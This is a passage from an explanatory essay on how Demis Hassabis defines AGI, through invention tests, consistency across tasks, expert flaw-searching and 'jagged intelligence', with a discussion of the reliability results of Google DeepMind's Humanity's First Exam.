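These results refute the description of AI as an average of human knowledge, since no average of what people knew contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They don't meet Hassabis's standard for invention, because people posed both problems. He had stated that standard 17 months before the first solution, so he can't fairly be accused of raising it afterwards.

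There is much less evidence that AI can propose something equally important. Machines have made conjectures, and Rangarajan mentioned the Ramanujan Machine, a project whose software produces unproved formulas for constants such as pi. But Hassabis wants conjectures that mathematicians agree are "super meaningful", and no machine-made conjecture yet comes close to the standing of Riemann's. When Hassabis spoke to Manyika, before either proof, he said the answer to the relativity test was "clearly no". In October 2026 he was still proposing the 1911 version of the test, according to Kanchwala's report.

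The lack of a famous example is weaker evidence than it looks, because conjectures take time to become famous. Riemann made a few brief attempts to prove his hypothesis, then set it aside because he didn't need a proof for the work he was doing. David Hilbert put the hypothesis on his list of problems for the new century 41 years later. If an AI proposed an equally good conjecture in 2026, mathematicians might not yet recognize how good it was.

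### Most people never invent a theory

One objection is that hardly anyone passes these tests. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 could read the same physics as Einstein but didn't find general relativity. Even Planck, who started quantum theory, would fail the 1911 test.

Hassabis replies that AGI means more than typical human ability. He gave Manyika a more careful reason, which is that "we won't really know for sure" that a system is fully general until it matches everything human brains are known to have done. By that reasoning, failing a test gives grounds to doubt that a system is general but doesn't prove that it isn't.

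Hassabis's admiration for scientists may explain why physics gets so much of the attention. When Perrigo suggested that he was describing the difference between a scientist and a technologist, Hassabis liked the phrasing and said scientists were the people he had always admired. He has also designed games for a living, which may be why Go is the other example. His formula covers every human capability and does not give a new theory of gravity more weight than raising a child or calming an angry crowd.

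## Consistency across tasks as a requirement

Besides invention, Hassabis requires AGI to be consistent, meaning that it performs reliably across all cognitive tasks and has no obvious weakness. He wouldn't call a system AGI if it could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911 but couldn't count the mugs on a table.

In January 2025, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the models of the day were very strong in some things but "surprisingly weak and flawed in other areas". In the next sentence, he said that from an AGI "you'd want" to see "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks", a mild phrasing that could express a wish rather than a requirement.

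By May 2025, Hassabis was treating consistency as a condition for AGI. At Google I/O, in the same answer in which he made the brain's architecture his standard, he said that for something to be called AGI "it would need to be consistent", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He proposed measuring consistency by how long it takes to find an obvious flaw. He said anybody could find one in the chatbots of 2025 within minutes, such as a school maths problem they got wrong or a basic game they couldn't play. A team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in an AGI.

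Hassabis had already expressed part of this idea in 2022, when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human, was more of a thought experiment than a formal test. Turing hadn't specified how much the judge should know or how long the test should last. Hassabis recalled that someone had once claimed a pass for a program that pretended to be a child. He preferred to test a system on thousands or even millions of tasks. A system with a weak area would presumably fail the tasks in that area, so the proposal already implied some consistency, but he didn't mention people looking for flaws. His 2025 version brings back the judge and specifies both details that Turing left out.

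Legg combined two kinds of testing before Hassabis did so at length. In October 2023, he told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that he would want a very comprehensive suite of tests, and then people deliberately trying to find something that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they found nothing, he would say "we're probably there".

### The two-part test

Hassabis described his own two-part test for AGI on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025. The first part is a "brute force" test on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans are known to do. In the second part, several hundred leading specialists, whom he called "the Terence Taos of each subject area", spend a month or two looking for an obvious flaw in the system. If they can't find one, he said, "you can be pretty confident we have a fully general system".

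There is no complete list of human capabilities, but the experts don't need one for this search. Legg had made the same point to Patel, saying that there may be something people can do that the machine can't, but if nobody can find it with some effort, the machine is an AGI for all practical purposes.

Fridman objected that the experts would soon take the system's incredible abilities for granted and focus on its mistakes. He said that humans have obvious limits too, and gave his own way of talking as an example. He wondered whether one astonishing achievement, like AlphaGo's move 37, would be more convincing than 10,000 tasks.

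Hassabis said "Exactly" and asked for both blanket testing, to establish consistency, and "lighthouse moments" such as a new physical theory or a game as good as Go. His reply accepts Fridman's suggestion but doesn't answer his objection. Any human would fail the two-part test, probably within minutes, because an expert could ask a great physicist to do something outside physics, such as translate Portuguese.

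Legg has a better answer. He described the two phases again on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025. He also gave the searchers "a month or two", and would even let them look inside the AI. But his test is for minimal AGI, so a failure counts only if people can typically do the task. An AI could pass without speaking Portuguese, for example, but not if it couldn't count to seven.

### How few mistakes?

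Hassabis didn't give a pass mark for the tens of thousands of tasks. If there were 10,000, each a single question, a system that answered each correctly 99% of the time would fail about 100.

If passing requires no failures at all, the system needs to be far more reliable. Let p be its chance of getting one task right. If errors are independent, its chance of getting all 10,000 right is p^10,000. For even a 50% chance of passing, p must be about 0.99993, which means roughly one error in 14,000 tasks, a lower error rate than any person achieves.

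The result reverses if each task is a set of 100 questions and people typically get 90 of them right. A system that is right 99% of the time would then almost certainly match people on all 10,000 tasks, because it would hardly ever miss more than ten questions in a set.

The expert search is an even stricter test. If 300 experts each ask 50 questions a day for 40 working days, they ask 600,000 in all, and a system that is 99.993% reliable gets about 40 of them wrong. Hassabis asks for no *obvious* flaw, which is a much weaker requirement than no error. He can't mean that one mistake is enough to fail, since that would rule out even a system this reliable.

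Hassabis has never defined "obvious", though. His examples suggest a kind of task that most people manage and the system repeatedly gets wrong. He can't just mean "quick to find", since the experts get two months. On that reading, two systems could both score 99% on 10,000 tasks, but one whose 100 errors all involved reading a clock would have an obvious flaw, while one whose errors were scattered might not. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, is also an odd choice for finding such flaws, because experts of his rank are better placed to find subtle mistakes in their own fields.

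### "Jagged intelligence"

Hassabis calls inconsistency across tasks "jagged intelligence", a term he borrowed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) traces the idea to a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. Dell'Acqua's group studied management consultants using GPT-4 and described a "jagged frontier", meaning that the model can do one task well and another badly even when both look equally hard to a person.

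Hassabis described this unevenness in January and May 2025 without using the word. He used it with Fridman in July, and in August it was a chapter title in Google AI's *Demis Hassabis on shipping momentum, better evals and world models* (2025). Dell'Acqua and Karpathy were describing the models available at the time, but Hassabis turned the description into a test for AGI by saying that a true AGI wouldn't be uneven in this way.

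His strictest wording came at the All-In Summit in September 2025. According to The Singju Post, he called it "a nonsense" for rival companies to describe their models as "PhD intelligences". He said the models had some PhD-level capabilities, but general intelligence would mean "performing across the board at the PhD level". They could still make simple mistakes in high school maths and counting, which "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system". Read literally, this standard would exclude people with PhDs, who also miscount things, and it is much stricter than the I/O version, which allowed an AGI to have a hole if it took months to find.

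In December Hannah Fry, the host of Google DeepMind's podcast, asked Hassabis why models that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made mistakes in school maths. He added that they couldn't play decent chess. He thought there were several causes and that each could be fixed, after which "you can see what's left".

Hassabis suggested that one cause was the form in which a model receives its input. Software cuts text into chunks called tokens before the model processes it, so a word like "strawberry" may arrive as two or three chunks instead of ten letters. A model asked to count the r's may not have received the separate letters. He said something similar could happen with images.

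Another was poor use of thinking time. Models could by then work through a problem before answering, but they didn't reliably use that time to check their work, and he estimated progress on this at perhaps 50%. They also tended to answer when they should have admitted uncertainty. He compared them to a person on a bad day who says the first thing that comes to mind.

He drew the same contrast in an Axios interview that month. According to TeamDay's summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he wanted consistency as well as abilities that models still lacked, such as continual learning and long-term planning.

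Hassabis also has a commercial reason to care about consistency. In an interview summarized by Stellar Moments, he said that being good at 95% of a task was no use to somebody who wanted to "fire and forget". He has a point, since an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without an error only 36% of the time. But this is a reason to want reliable products, not to make consistency a requirement for AGI, because an employee who needs supervision is still generally intelligent.

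### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, a test of roughly the inconsistency Hassabis had been complaining about. It has 544 easy questions in 136 families, each made up of one original question and three close variants. The tasks include counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

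Kelly and colleagues have come about as close as anyone has to defining Hassabis's "obvious". They started from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, if people could solve it without expertise, and if a leading model's failure would look absurd.

The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But the questions were grouped into families of four, and to pass a family, a model had to answer every question correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in all. The top five passed an average of 85.8% of families. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 passed 18.6%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

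Astra's errors were clustered. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, so if its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did much better than that because its errors were concentrated in certain families. In the families it failed, it got between four and five of the 16 answers wrong on average. This pattern looks more like a few weak spots than random error, and Hassabis calls systems with such weak spots jagged.

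Yet with repeated tries, all five models could solve every family. They had the abilities but didn't use them dependably. Consistency is therefore a requirement beyond the core formula, since a system might show every human capability in some attempts and still not be consistent.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. That fits Hassabis's suggestion that some mistakes begin with how a model takes in an image, which more thinking can't easily fix. The proportion partly reflects the choice of questions, since 316 of the 544 include a picture (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

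Kelly and colleagues used an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. The exam therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and the 86% doesn't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. The models also couldn't search the web or run code. Hassabis's test applies to a whole system, and a system that could enlarge part of a picture and count again might do better.

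The human results give Fridman's objection some support, because if an occasional wrong answer to an easy question ruled out general intelligence, it would rule out the human raters too. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters answered each original question correctly, but that the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored well above that, even though the questions were chosen partly because they had fooled a model.

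Google is now funding its own search for flaws in AI models. Until 15 December, anyone can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, such as ones about counting mugs, for a share of $50,000 in prizes. Rojas says the prizes will be merchandise. The contest lasts three weeks, about half the time Hassabis would give his experts, and entrants don't need mathematical training.
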